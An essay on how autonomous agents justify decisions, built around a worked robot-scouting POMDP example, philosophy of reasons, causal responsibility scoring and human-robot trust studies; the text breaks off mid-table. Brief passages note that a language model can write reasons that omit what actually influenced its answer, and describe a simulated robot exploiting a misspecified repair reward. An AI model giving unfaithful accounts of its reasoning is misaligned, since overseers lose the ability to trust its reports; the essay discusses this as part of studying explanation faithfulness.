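# How autonomous agents can justify their decisions: beliefs, values, goals, conditions, statistics and written reasons

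## How an agent reaches a decision and what it could report about it

An autonomous agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, usually many in sequence, to pursue an objective. Examples include a warehouse robot that picks its own route, a program that controls a set of traffic lights, and a language model that books a trip by calling one website after another. People who work alongside such systems, or are responsible for them, often need to know why an agent acted as it did or why they should follow its advice. The answer may be an explanation, which describes what led to the decision, or a justification, which gives grounds for thinking the decision reasonable. It can draw on quantities inside the agent, records of past behaviour, or text that the agent generates, and agents differ greatly in what they can provide.

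Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) recall in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that builders of expert systems, an earlier generation of rule-based advisory programs, long considered the ability to explain and justify decisions essential for deployment. A research programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, later did much to shape the newer field of explainable AI. Many early advances in that field concerned single predictions, such as the label a neural network gives to a picture. Sequences of decisions are harder to explain, because a method that highlights which inputs influenced one action doesn't show how the action serves the agent's aims over the whole task or what the agent plans to do about its consequences.

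### The vocabulary of sequential decisions

In a constructed example, a robot scouts a building ahead of a human teammate, then advises the teammate either to put on protective gear or to go in without it. The building is either dangerous or safe, and each scan by the robot's sensor raises an alarm or comes back clear. Putting on gear takes time, which carries a penalty of 1. Entering a dangerous building without gear carries a penalty of 20. Gear protects completely, and the teammate always follows the advice. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, ran similar simulated reconnaissance missions with a robot that filled sentence templates from the parts of its decision model.

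The *state* is the part of the situation that matters to the task, here "dangerous" or "safe". An *action* is an option open to the agent, here one of the two pieces of advice. An *observation* is the data from the sensors, which can be misleading. The *reward* is a number that scores an outcome for the agent. Penalties are negative rewards, so gear scores −1 and an unprotected entry into danger scores −20. A *policy* is the rule that selects an action based on the information the agent has. A programmer may write it, or the agent may learn it from experience.

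When the agent can observe the state directly, the standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every combination of present state and action. It is called "Markov" because it assumes that these chances depend only on the present state and action. Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that this assumption does not limit the model in principle, because a designer can always include the relevant history in the state.

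Few robots have such a clear view of their state. The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) therefore adds a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. Murphy gives the example of a maze where the image of a door could match many locations, each of which may call for a different action. An agent should take account of everything it has observed and done so far, because it does worse if it reacts only to its latest observation.

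That history grows with every step. Agents that follow the theory replace it with a *belief state*, which assigns a probability to each possible state. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, describe the belief state as a sufficient statistic of the history, which means that an agent can choose as well from these probabilities as from the full history. "Belief" is a technical term for the probabilities and implies nothing about whether a machine has a mind.

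### From a scan to a probability

Before any scan, the building that the scouting robot is checking has a 20% chance of being dangerous. A scan raises an alarm with probability 70% if the building is dangerous and 10% if it is safe. Scans are independent given the building's true state, so in a dangerous building, for example, a scan that fails to raise an alarm doesn't change the chance that the next one will fail too.

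Suppose the robot scans once and the scan comes back clear. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of danger:

P(danger | clear) = P(clear | danger) × P(danger) / P(clear)

A clear scan has probability 0.3 in a dangerous building and 0.9 in a safe one. The top of the fraction is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The bottom adds the two ways of getting a clear scan, 0.06 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.78. The chance of danger is now 0.06/0.78, or 7.7%. Counting buildings gives the same figure. Out of 100 buildings, 20 are dangerous and 6 of those give a clear scan; 80 are safe and 72 of those give a clear scan. So 6 of the 78 buildings with a clear scan are dangerous.

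For a POMDP in general, the rule also has to allow for a world that changes while the agent acts. Lauri and colleagues write it as

b′(s′) = P(o′ | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o′ | b, a)

where b is the old belief, a the action just taken, o′ the observation that followed, and b′(s′) the new probability of state s′. The sum runs over every state s in which the world might have been, and predicts where it has gone since. The factor in front of the sum raises the probability of states that make the observation likely and lowers the rest. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. Since the robot's building does not change between scans, the sum shrinks to the old probability, and the simple version of the rule is enough.

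### From a probability to a choice

A belief does not yet pick an action. For that the agent needs to compare what each action will bring, including what comes later. The usual yardstick is the *return*, the total of all future rewards with later ones scaled down:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 today if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. If γ is 0, the agent considers only the immediate reward.

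The value estimate Q is the expected discounted return of an action:

Q(s, a) = E(G | start in state s, take action a, then follow the policy)

E stands for the average over everything that chance may bring. Where the state is hidden, the belief b takes the place of s, and for an agent that chooses as well as possible from then on, Q splits into a part for now and a part for later:

Q(b, a) = R(b, a) + γ Σ P(o′ | b, a) V(b′)

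R(b, a) is the expected immediate reward. V(b′) is the value of the best action from the updated belief b′. The sum weights each V(b′) by the probability of the observation that leads to b′.

The episode ends once the scouting robot gives its advice, so Q includes no future rewards. Going in with gear gives a reward of −1 whether or not there is danger, so Q(gear) = −1. Going in without gear gives −20 if there is danger and 0 otherwise. The probability of danger is 0.077, so Q(no gear) = −20 × 0.077 = −1.54. The robot therefore advises gear, which has the smaller expected loss, even though its only scan found nothing.

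Gear is the better choice as long as 20p is greater than 1, where p is the chance of danger, so the advice would change if p fell below 1/20, or 5%. Weather forecasters call this calculation the cost-loss model. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) compares the cost C of protection with the loss L from an event that strikes without it, and shows that always protecting has a lower expected loss than never protecting once the event's probability exceeds C/L. The paper's worked example has a ratio of 1/10, which is typical for users of weather warnings. The robot's ratio is 1/20, so it starts advising protection at half that probability.

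The same arithmetic covers every result that one or two scans can give.

| Scans so far | Chance of danger | Q(gear) | Q(no gear) | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | −1 | −4 | Gear |
| One clear | 7.7% | −1 | −1.54 | Gear |
| One alarm | 63.6% | −1 | −12.73 | Gear |
| Two clear | 2.7% | −1 | −0.54 | No gear |
| One clear, one alarm | 36.8% | −1 | −7.37 | Gear |
| Two alarms | 92.5% | −1 | −18.49 | Gear |

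One scan cannot change the advice, whatever its result, but two can, so the part of Q that concerns the future matters again. Suppose that after a clear first scan the robot may scan again without penalty, with γ at 1. The second scan has an 85.4% probability of coming back clear, in which case the robot will send its teammate in without gear, at an expected penalty of 0.54. If the scan raises an alarm instead, the robot will advise gear, at a penalty of 1. Averaging the two gives Q(scan again) = −0.61, which is higher than the Q-value of either kind of immediate advice. A robot free to choose would therefore scan again unless the second scan carried a penalty of more than 0.39, so the example assumes that there is time for only one scan.

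Lauri and colleagues use a textbook problem with the same structure. An agent must choose between two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure. Opening the right door gives a reward of 10, opening the wrong one gives −100, and listening gives −1 and locates the tiger correctly 85% of the time. After the agent has listened once, opening the door that seems safe has an expected reward of −6.5, so listening again is the best action, though an observer who sees only that the agent keeps listening might call it hesitant. If the second sound agrees with the first, the probability that the door is safe rises to 97% and the expected reward of opening it rises to about 6.7.

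### Which agents hold these numbers

Different machinery could produce the advice to wear gear, and not all of it contains a 7.7% or a −1.54.

A *planner* contains both. It computes its choice from explicit models of how the world changes, what the sensors deliver and what outcomes are worth. An expert supplies these models, or the designers fit them to data beforehand. For the scouting robot, the models consist of five numbers: 20%, 70%, 10%, 1 and 20. Some planners work out a policy for all possible beliefs before the mission and then look up each action. Others compute an action for the current belief, carry it out, observe the result and repeat. According to Lauri and colleagues, exact methods that plan ahead for every belief can handle problems with up to a few dozen states, and robots rely on approximations for larger ones. The belief or expected return that a planner reports may therefore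 be an estimate.

Some planners and other rule-based agents use logic instead of probabilities. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, for example, stores statements it treats as true, its goals, and the plans it has adopted. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) assigns executive decisions, such as which waypoint to visit next, to a BDI agent because its symbols are relatively easy to inspect, and limits neural networks to narrower jobs such as classifying images. The design also sends all the system's information to one place, where a component that builds explanations can reach it. An agent can report only information it was designed to keep, and a part that runs entirely separately from the decision-making is difficult to explain afterwards.

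*Value-based reinforcement learners* hold Q and little else. Reinforcement learning is the method of improving a policy through trial, error and reward, and its best-known value-based form, Q-learning, keeps an estimate for each action in each situation. After every step it nudges the estimate towards what happened:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the estimate. A version of the scouting robot could train this way in a simulator, treating "one clear scan" as its situation. If its estimate for going in without gear is −1.5 and α is 0.1, a safe entry, with reward 0, would move the estimate to −1.35, while an injury would move it to −3.35. Over many entries, with a shrinking learning rate,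 the estimate settles near −1.54. This robot recommends the same action as the planner and can report the same two returns, but it stores only an average that combines the chance of danger, the sensor's miss rate and the penalty for an injury, not the separate values.

In a *policy network*, a neural network turns the input directly into an action or into a probability for each action. According to Murphy's overview of learning methods, REINFORCE, one of the simplest, learns only the policy. The scouting robot's network might give gear a probability of 0.97, which is the chance that the robot will choose gear, not the chance of danger. Many popular methods are hybrids, such as actor-critic methods, which train a policy (the actor) together with a value estimate (the critic). If the designers keep the critic after training, they can use it to estimate the return. Networks with memory carry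 a summary of past observations from step to step, which can partly serve as a belief state. But Murphy notes that these networks do not represent belief or uncertainty explicitly. Any information the network holds about the danger is spread over many unlabelled numbers.

*From Features to Actions* (2026) describes the work of *language-model agents* as sequences of observations, reasoning steps and tool invocations. For example, the model reads a sensor report, writes some intermediate text, calls a program and reads the result. The underlying network computes probabilities for the next piece of text, and none of these is the probability of danger in a given building. The agent can still write "the chance of danger is 7.7%", and it may have reached that figure by working through Bayes' rule in its own text, by calling a planner, or by neither method. It is the only one of these agents that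 produces fluent reasons without extra machinery, and people can read its log of steps and tool calls, unlike the activity of a policy network.

Engineers can still justify the decisions of an agent that has no readable beliefs or values. They can fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate the agent's policy and then quote the surrogate's rules, or they can run the agent many times and count what it does. A record of past missions can supply a statistic for any of these robots, regardless of their internal design.

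### One piece of advice, several justifications

Researchers have not agreed on a taxonomy of these explanations. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by what each method explains and how. It counts 176 works on whole policies, 90 on single actions and only 13 on sequences of actions. Baier and colleagues distinguish explanations of the decision sequence and what influences it, explanations of the algorithm, and explanations of the environment. They call for a unified taxonomy across planning, reinforcement learning and robotics.

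We can also sort justifications by their content. Each sentence in the following table justifies the same advice, to wear gear after one clear scan. The mission records and simulated runs are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Form of justification | What the robot could say | Where the content comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | "After one clear scan, the chance of danger in this building is 7.7%." | The belief state |
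| Value estimate | "The expected cost is 1 with gear and 1.54 without it." | The Q of each action |
| Goal | "My task is to get you through the search unharmed at little cost in time, and gear serves that." | The objective behind the reward |
| Predicted outcome | "If the building is dangerous, you will be injured without gear; with gear you will only lose some time." | The model of what actions lead to |
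| Condition on observations | "One clear scan is not enough for me to advise going in without gear; two clear scans would be." | The policy, or a surrogate for it |
| Statistic from past data | "Of 260 buildings that gave one clear scan on earlier missions, 20 were dangerous." | The record of missions |
| Statistic from the policy | "In 1,000 simulated missions I advised gear every time a single scan came back clear." | Repeated runs of the agent |
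| Written reason | "The scan is reassuring, but the sensor misses some threats and gear costs you little, so put it on." | Text from a language model |

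## Explaining a decision and justifying it

An account of the robot's advice may be a true explanation or a good justification without being both. Philosophers have long studied the same distinction in human action.

### Reasons that motivate and reasons that favour

A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of an action. A *motivating reason* is one that the person acting takes to count in favour of the action, and that guides what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will help to reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it. If the government introduced the tax for that purpose, this was also its motivating reason. If it instead acted because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, reducing child obesity is still a normative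 reason for the tax, but it doesn't explain why the government introduced it.

In the opposite case, Shakespeare's Othello kills his wife Desdemona because he wrongly believes that she has been unfaithful. His belief explains the killing, but nothing justifies it. The encyclopedia entry again separates two reasons. The supposed infidelity, which never happened, motivated Othello, while the fact that he believed in it explains his action. An explanation can therefore be true even though the belief it mentions is false.

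Both cases can arise with robots. If the scouting robot's designer mistakenly enters the penalty for an injury as 2 instead of 20, then after a clear scan the robot calculates an expected loss of 0.15 without gear and 1 with it, and advises its teammate to go in unprotected. "I expected a smaller loss without gear" is a true explanation of this bad advice. Another company's robot might advise gear at every building because the company's lawyers insisted on it. It could still quote the planner's figures, 1.54 without gear and 1 with it, which would be a good argument for gear even though they had no influence on its advice.

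A building that turns out to be safe complicates the justification, because philosophers disagree about whether facts that nobody knew at the time can determine what a person had reason to do. Suppose someone orders a gin and tonic and receives a glass of petrol that looks just like one. *Objectivists* hold that this person has no normative reason to drink it, because only the facts count, while *perspectivists* hold that the reasonable but false belief that it is gin and tonic gives them one. A robot has to give its advice before anyone knows the state of the building, so the perspectivist standard is the practical one for judging its decisions. After one clear scan, advising gear is still the better choice, even though the gear will prove unnecessary in 12 buildings out of 13.

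### What AI researchers mean by justification

Builders of expert systems encountered this distinction in the early 1980s. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) started from a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose useful and poisonous doses lie close together. The program could translate its code and the steps it had run for a patient into English, reporting, for example, that it had set a reduction factor of 0.75 because the patient's calcium level was above 10. It couldn't justify the reduction medically, by saying that high calcium and digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can set off a dangerous rhythm. When medical students and fellows tried the program in 1979, they sometimes asked for this kind of justification, and Swartout had to give it himself.

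The adviser's programmers had used medical knowledge to write its rules but left that knowledge out of the program, which worked without it. To let the adviser justify its rules, Swartout built a second program that wrote the adviser and recorded how it did so, using a model of medical causes and general principles of treatment. One principle was that if a finding in the patient adds to a dangerous effect of the drug, the adviser should check for that finding and reduce the dose. Matching this principle against the causal model produced separate rules for high calcium and low potassium. When a doctor asked why the adviser wanted to know the potassium level, the system could trace the rule back through the record and state the causal chain behind it.

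Swartout also considered the simpler method of storing hand-written explanations beside the code. Its drawback is that programmers can change the code and forget to update the explanations, which then no longer describe the program accurately.

Similarly, the scouting robot can derive its 5% threshold from the penalties of 1 for a delay and 20 for an injury, but it has no record of why the person who set those penalties considered an injury 20 times as bad as a delay.

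In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) extend the demand for explanation to agents that plan and act over long periods. They want such an agent to state which alternatives it considered and why it chose as it did, report its actions at different levels of detail, and explain where events departed from the plan and how it adapted. It should describe all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people recognise.

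Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, then defined three abilities:

- An agent has *explainable agency* if it can provide the reasons for its activities on request.
- It has *normative agency* if it follows the norms of its society as far as possible, including laws, customs and moral rules.
- It has *justified agency* if it follows those norms and explains its activities in terms of them.

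Langley's example is a driver who takes a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital, speeding, running red lights and driving on the pavement. The driver's defence is that saving a life matters more than traffic law or politeness, so the explanation consists almost entirely of norms, including the ones the driver broke. Langley suggests that an agent with the first two abilities will have the third without extra mechanisms, because designers can encode norms in much the same way as goals. Langley proposes testing this hypothesis in simulated city driving. It would fail if, for instance, norms needed a richer kind of explanation than goals do.

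For Langley, an explanation must give insight into why the agent acted, so a plausible story made up afterwards does not count. This requirement also rules out opaque policies learned from large training sets. A justification in this sense must also be a true explanation.

Other papers treat explaining and justifying as separate. Letia and Groza (2013), in *Justificatory and Explanatory Argumentation for Committing Agents*, point out that losing a job may explain a theft without justifying it. Their formal logic has one operator for "t justifies F" and another for "t explains F". If an agent derives a conclusion from two premises and can explain but not justify one of them, the conclusion counts as explained but not as justified. They also note that people judge an argument both by whether it justifies its claim and by whether it convinces an audience. Luebbers and colleagues, who study robots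 that advise people, use "justification" for explanations meant to convince. Whether an argument convinces depends partly on the listener, so a justification in that sense can succeed even if it is false or had nothing to do with the decision.

### Zerilli's defence of incomplete explanations

Langley's standard would exclude many of the explanations that researchers now produce for neural networks. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) defends such explanations for one purpose, letting people assess whether an automated decision was justified. The argument concerns supervised systems, which learn to make predictions from labelled examples. Zerilli argues that an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires is often enough for this purpose if it tracks the system's behaviour, even if it leaves out most of the system's workings. The argument has four steps.

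1. A machine that takes over a human role should, by default, meet the standards that applied to the human. People judge officials by the beliefs and aims that the officials give as reasons. The workings of a human brain are at least as hard to follow as those of a neural network, so opacity alone is no ground for asking more of the machine.
2. These explanations also have merits of their own. They are short enough to understand: a council that bans tall buildings can tell residents that it wants to protect the area's recreational facilities, which is far more useful to them than brain scans of the councillors. They also support predictions about other cases, and successful predictions help to confirm that the stated reasons were the real ones.
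3. It makes sense to attribute beliefs and desires to a network. Zerilli follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent makes its behaviour easier to predict. A network's beliefs are its inputs and the generalisations it has learned. Such a description can be simple: researchers found that they could predict the output of one tool for assessing offenders, which used 137 variables, from just age and number of previous convictions.
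4. Existing techniques can supply explanations of this kind. One of them, LIME, revealed that an image classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Anyone who learns that the network "believes" snow indicates a wolf has all they need to dismiss its reasoning.

The explanation gives someone who knows about sentencing, lending or wolves enough to judge the decision, though it doesn't make the decision right. Zerilli allows exceptions. One system found that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover, probably because hospitals treat them more aggressively. To assess the system's recommendation, a doctor needs to know about this treatment as well as that the system relied on asthma.

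The main objection is that an account can fit behaviour without describing its cause. Zerilli considers a model that scores offenders on age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race. An explanation that cited race might predict the scores well, even though race is not an input to the model.

Zerilli grants that this explanation would be somewhat misleading but thinks it would still be valuable, because it would pick up a real correlation. A more general reply is that an attributed belief can help justify a decision without matching any component inside the machine, as long as it helps people predict what the system does. The reasons people give are idealised too, and nobody knows how accurately they reflect human motives. Zerilli adds that supervised systems are not sophisticated enough to have deceptive motives, so their "reasons" should be at least as faithful as those of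 people.

This is a good answer to critics who demand completeness, but it is less convincing on causes. An offender who is told that race produced a high score might challenge the wrong thing, since there is no entry for race to correct. Correcting an error in the criminal record, however, could change the score. Predictions based on race would also fail wherever the correlation broke down.

We also can't assume that every agent explains itself in good faith, since a language model can write a reason that omits what influenced its answer. Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations*, note that the causes an explainer proposes may not be the correct ones, or even the ones it believes. They want people to be able to verify both an explanation and how the system generated it.

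Agents that act also need a fuller account of their desires than Zerilli's predictors do, because those predictors aim only to make a certain kind of prediction. For example, if the scouting robot believes there is a 7.7% chance of danger, it advises gear when an injury counts as 20 but gives the opposite advice when an injury counts as 10.

Zerilli's second step requires that the stated factors were "in fact operative", meaning that an observer could use them to predict the same outcome if events were replayed. The check would be stricter if the observer also changed one factor in the replay, because the result could show whether that factor was a cause or was only correlated with one.

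### Accuracy, faithfulness and support

These arguments depend on three properties, and a justification can have any one of them without the others. *Accuracy* means that what the justification states about the world or the record is true. *Faithfulness* means that the factor it names helped produce the decision. *Support* means that its content, if true, favours the chosen action over the alternatives.

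The table applies the three tests to reasons the scouting robot might give after one clear scan. The robot is a planner whose five numbers come from an expert. In the last row, the designer has mistyped the penalty for an injury as 2.

| Advice | Reason given | Accurate? | Faithful? | Supports the advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gear | "The chance of danger is 7.7%, and gear is worth wearing above 5%." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
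| Gear | "Of 260 buildings that gave one clear scan on earlier missions, 20 were dangerous." | Yes | No: the planner never consults the record | Yes |
| Gear | "The scan raised an alarm." | No | No | Yes |
| Gear | "The scan came back clear." | Yes | No | No |
| No gear | "The expected loss is 0.15 without gear and 1 with it." | No | Yes | Yes |

In philosophy, a *pro tanto* reason is a consideration that favours an action but may be outweighed by others. For example, "Gear protects you completely" is a reason to use gear after any number of scans, but after two clear scans, the time the gear takes outweighs the protection. To show that the advice was right, a justification must include enough of the competing considerations to settle which option is better.

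A listener who knows the task can often judge without help whether the reasons support the decision. To check whether the reasons are accurate, the listener needs evidence about the building or the missions. To check whether they are faithful to how the agent decided, the listener needs access to the agent, or at least the chance to run it again under different conditions.

### A causal test for faithfulness

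The basic test of whether a factor is a reason for an action is to change that factor, hold the rest fixed and see whether the action changes. The robot advises going in with gear whether its one scan raises an alarm or comes back clear, and it would do so without any scan. An explanation that cites the scan may therefore describe it accurately, but it doesn't give a reason for the advice. The initial estimate of 20% passes the test, because if it had been 10%, a clear scan would have reduced the chance of danger to 3.6%, and the robot would have advised going in without gear.

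The basic test can miss causes when two factors are each sufficient for the decision. Suppose the scan did raise an alarm, and the briefing put the initial estimate at 20% but could have put it at 10%. Changing the alarm to a clear scan doesn't change the advice, because an estimate of 20% is enough for gear. Changing the estimate to 10% doesn't either, because the alarm raises it to 43.8%. Tested one at a time, neither factor counts as a cause, even though the robot would have advised no gear if both had been different.

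Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, use a definition that handles such cases. They represent the agent's decision-making as a *structural causal model*, which consists of background variables that the analyst holds fixed, variables that may count as causes, and equations that determine how the variables affect one another. In a model of a house fire, for example, the oxygen in the air would normally be a background variable.

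Let X be one or more of the possible causes, with actual value x. X = x is a *weak cause* of a decision if it meets two conditions:

1. X really had the value x, and the agent really made the decision.
2. There is some set W of other variables, possibly empty, with values w, and some alternative value x′ such that:
   - the decision changes if X becomes x′ and W becomes w;
   - the decision stays the same if X keeps the value x, even if some or all of the variables in W take the values w.

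The full definition adds a requirement about the remaining variables. Nashed and colleagues call W the witness set and score the *responsibility* of a cause as

ρ = 1 / (1 + |W|)

where |W| is the number of variables in the witness set. A factor that changes the decision by itself scores 1, and the score falls as more of the other variables have to change before the factor makes a difference.

The definition gives different answers for the robot's two scan results when the briefing and the scan are the possible causes. After an alarm, the advice depends on each factor only once the other has changed, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. After a clear scan, the briefing's 20% has a responsibility of 1. The clear scan is not a cause of the advice, because replacing it with an alarm leads to gear whichever estimate the briefing gives.

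For Markov decision processes, Nashed and colleagues build two causal models. The first keeps the policy fixed and varies features of the agent's current situation, such as the robot's scan. The second keeps the situation fixed and varies the rewards (such as the penalty for an injury), the transition probabilities or the values of later states. Its equations compute the best policy, so changing a reward means recomputing what the agent would do.

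A test of the method used a simulated robot that moves around a grid with four goals and breaks down unless it gets repairs in time. In one scenario, the robot turned left with two steps remaining before a breakdown. The time to failure had the highest responsibility score, 0.85, because the robot would have broken down on the direct route to the nearest goal.

In two other scenarios, the robot started in the same place and also moved left. When a repair carried a penalty of 1, the rewards at the first and third goals were both causes of the move. When a repair earned a reward of 2, only the third goal's reward was a cause. The robot planned to collect the repair reward repeatedly and would never have reached the first goal. Nashed and colleagues point to this as a way to detect a badly specified objective. It is also an example of a true explanation for a bad decision, since the analysis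 correctly traces the robot's move to a mistake in the rewards.

The cause of a move may also differ from what an observer would guess. In another scenario, the robot's move had a 60% chance of taking it to the second goal, but the first goal contributed most to the move's expected value. "I'm heading for the second goal" would have told the observer where the robot was likely to end up, but not the main reason it moved.

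Exact analysis soon takes too much computation, because the number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of variables. Nashed and colleagues therefore offer an algorithm, MeanRESP, that averages responsibility over many altered cases and can work from a random sample of them. The sampled version never identifies a false cause, but it can miss real ones. The results also depend on which variables the analyst chooses, since a variable treated as background can't be identified as a cause.

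The type of agent also limits the test. An engineer can change any of the scouting planner's five numbers and run the planner again. With a policy network, the engineer can change the scan and watch the output, but can't directly change the penalty or the chance of danger because the network has no separate entry for either.

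## Belief states as justification

In a belief-based justification, the agent reports how likely it considers some state of the world to be. For example, after a single clear scan, the scouting robot advises gear and adds, "I think there is a 7.7% chance of danger." A planner can take this figure directly from the belief state it used to choose, so the statement is faithful if the planner reports the figure correctly. The figure's accuracy depends on how well the robot's models fit the building and the sensor. Whether a 7.7% chance of danger supports the advice depends on the stakes, which the robot doesn't mention.

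### Observation, sensor model, belief and confidence

People easily run together four different things the robot could report after its scan:

- The *observation* is the reading itself: "The scan came back clear."
- The *sensor model* describes how readings relate to the world: "My sensor misses 30% of dangerous buildings and raises a false alarm at 10% of safe ones."
- The *belief* combines the reading, the sensor model and the estimate from before the scan: "There is a 7.7% chance of danger."
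- *Confidence in the choice* is the robot's estimate that its advice is right.

The sensor model determines how much an observation should change the belief. A clear scan is three times as likely in a safe building as in a dangerous one, so it cuts the odds of danger to a third, from 1:4 to 1:12, or a 7.7% chance. If the sensor missed 60% of dangerous buildings, the same scan would leave a 14.3% chance of danger. A teammate who hears only that the scan came back clear can't tell these two cases apart.

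The belief does not show which readings produced it. One clear scan and one alarm put the chance of danger at 36.8%. A robot that had never scanned, but whose briefing gave a 36.8% chance of danger, would hold the same belief and give the same advice. Knowing the readings would not change the choice between gear and no gear, but a technician checking whether the sensor works would want to know that two scans of one building disagreed.

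Confidence is the most ambiguous of the four. "I advise gear, and I'm 92% confident" might mean that the building is 92% likely to be safe, which is true but sounds like an argument against gear. It might mean that gear will probably be needed, which is false, since the chance of that is 7.7%. Or it might mean that gear is the better choice on the evidence so far, which is certain under the robot's model. A designer who includes a confidence figure has to specify which claim it refers to.

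### Why a building that is 92% safe can still call for gear

If the robot reports only that the building is 92% likely to be safe, its teammate could reasonably leave the gear behind. The report omits the 5% threshold. A complete justification would be: "There is a 7.7% chance of danger, and I advise gear above 5% because an injury would be 20 times as bad as the delay."

A teammate who sees both parts can tell which one they disagree with. Someone who knows that the building was cleared an hour ago will dispute the 7.7%, while someone who considers an injury only 10 times as bad as the delay can accept the 7.7% and still reject the advice. Reporting the belief separately from the advice also helps when the listener's stakes differ from those in the robot's reward function, because the listener can still use the probability.

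### Turning a decision model into sentences

The templates that Wang, Pynadath and Hill wrote for their reconnaissance robot keep these parts separate. Their companion paper, *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (2016), describes how the robot fills in each part. People write the wording beforehand, and the robot inserts values from its POMDP during the mission. The last column of the table applies the method to the scouting robot after one clear scan.

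| Part of the POMDP | How the robot fills in the template | Scouting robot's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Looks up the phrase for the action it chose | "Put on protective gear." |
| State | Inserts its current belief | "There is a 7.7% chance of danger." |
| Transition probabilities | Weights each possible outcome by the belief | "Without gear, you have a 7.7% chance of injury." |
| Observation | Looks up the phrase for the reading | "My scan found no threat." |
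| Observation probabilities | Inserts the sensor's error rate | "My sensor misses 30% of dangerous buildings." |
| Reward | Computes the expected reward for each goal separately and picks a favourable or unfavourable phrase | "Going in without gear is risky. Gear will slow you down a little." |

The templates refer to parts that every POMDP has, so designers can reuse the method for other tasks if they write new phrases for the actions, observations and goals. The original belief template reads "I am 67% confident about this assessment", where the assessment is that a building is safe or dangerous. In a footnote, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that probability and confidence are generally different and that they used one to approximate the other. The approximation is reasonable when a robot declares the likelier state, but it would mislead people if the robot recommended precautions against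 an unlikely danger, as the scouting robot does.

### An experiment with a faulty robot

Wang and colleagues tested two of these templates online. They recruited 160 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed data from the 140 with complete records. Each participant carried out three missions with one simulated robot, searching eight buildings in each mission. Entering a dangerous building without protective gear was fatal and sent the team back to the start. Putting the gear on took about 30 seconds, as did taking it off.

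The robot had a chemical and biological weapons sensor, a camera for spotting gunmen and a microphone. One version always assessed correctly whether a building was safe. The other had a broken camera that missed gunmen, so it sometimes declared a dangerous building safe. Participants received the robot's assessment alone, with a confidence figure, or with the readings of all three sensors.

| Robot | Explanation | Participants | Mission success | Correct decisions | Advice followed | Felt understanding (1–7) | Trust in ability (1–7) |
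|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Confidence | 19 | 97.1% | 91.9% | 84.6% | 5.51 | 6.15 |
| Faulty | Observations | 18 | 93.7% | 87.0% | 81.5% | 5.71 | 6.07 |
| Faulty | None | 31 | 52.2% | 71.9% | 74.2% | 3.66 | 4.31 |
| Reliable | Confidence | 23 | 94.7% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 5.53 | 6.18 |
| Reliable | Observations | 21 | 91.7% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 6.27 | 6.57 |
| Reliable | None | 30 | 77.4% | 93.4% | 93.4% | 5.82 | 6.39 |

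With the faulty robot, both explanations significantly improved every measure except how often people followed the advice, and the two explanations did not differ significantly. With the reliable robot, explanations did not significantly change any measure, possibly because people had little reason to study the explanations of a robot that was never wrong. But the groups were small, and mission success with the reliable robot ranged from 77.4% to 94.7%, so the study can't rule out a benefit in that case.

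The confidence figure helped because the faulty robot's sensors sometimes contradicted one another. When the camera saw nothing but the microphone picked up hostile talk, the robot might still declare the building safe, but with lower confidence. Participants could learn a rule such as ignoring assessments below 75%. They could use the sensor readings in a similar way, noticing the hostile talk and putting on gear whatever the robot's assessment.

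In an extra arm of the experiment, reported in the companion paper, participants received only the weapons sensor and camera readings. With the faulty robot, they succeeded in 43.0% of missions, no better than people who received no explanation. Even a participant who worked out that the camera was broken could not tell which buildings held gunmen. Wang and colleagues then added the microphone readings and cut a redundant sentence about gear, and success rose to 93.7%. True observations can therefore be of little use if they don't help the listener distinguish the cases that matter.

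The companion paper also reports that only the groups that received explanations had incomplete records. If the people who dropped out were those who found the task hard, the explanations would seem more helpful than they were, although the 18 exclusions from 220 recruits are too few to easily account for such a large gap.

### Feeling informed about a broken camera

Participants who saw only a confidence figure felt they understood how the robot made decisions, which worried Wang and colleagues. The figure didn't show how the robot worked, and participants couldn't learn from it that the camera needed repair. The study measured understanding only by asking participants whether they understood.

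A follow-up two years later, *Is It My Looks?* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2018), tested participants' knowledge of the robot directly. In it, 61 students at a US military school completed eight missions of 15 buildings each. The robot was wrong about three buildings in every mission. After each mission, the students had to name the parts of the robot that needed repair.

| Measure | No explanation | Confidence figure |
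|---|---|---|
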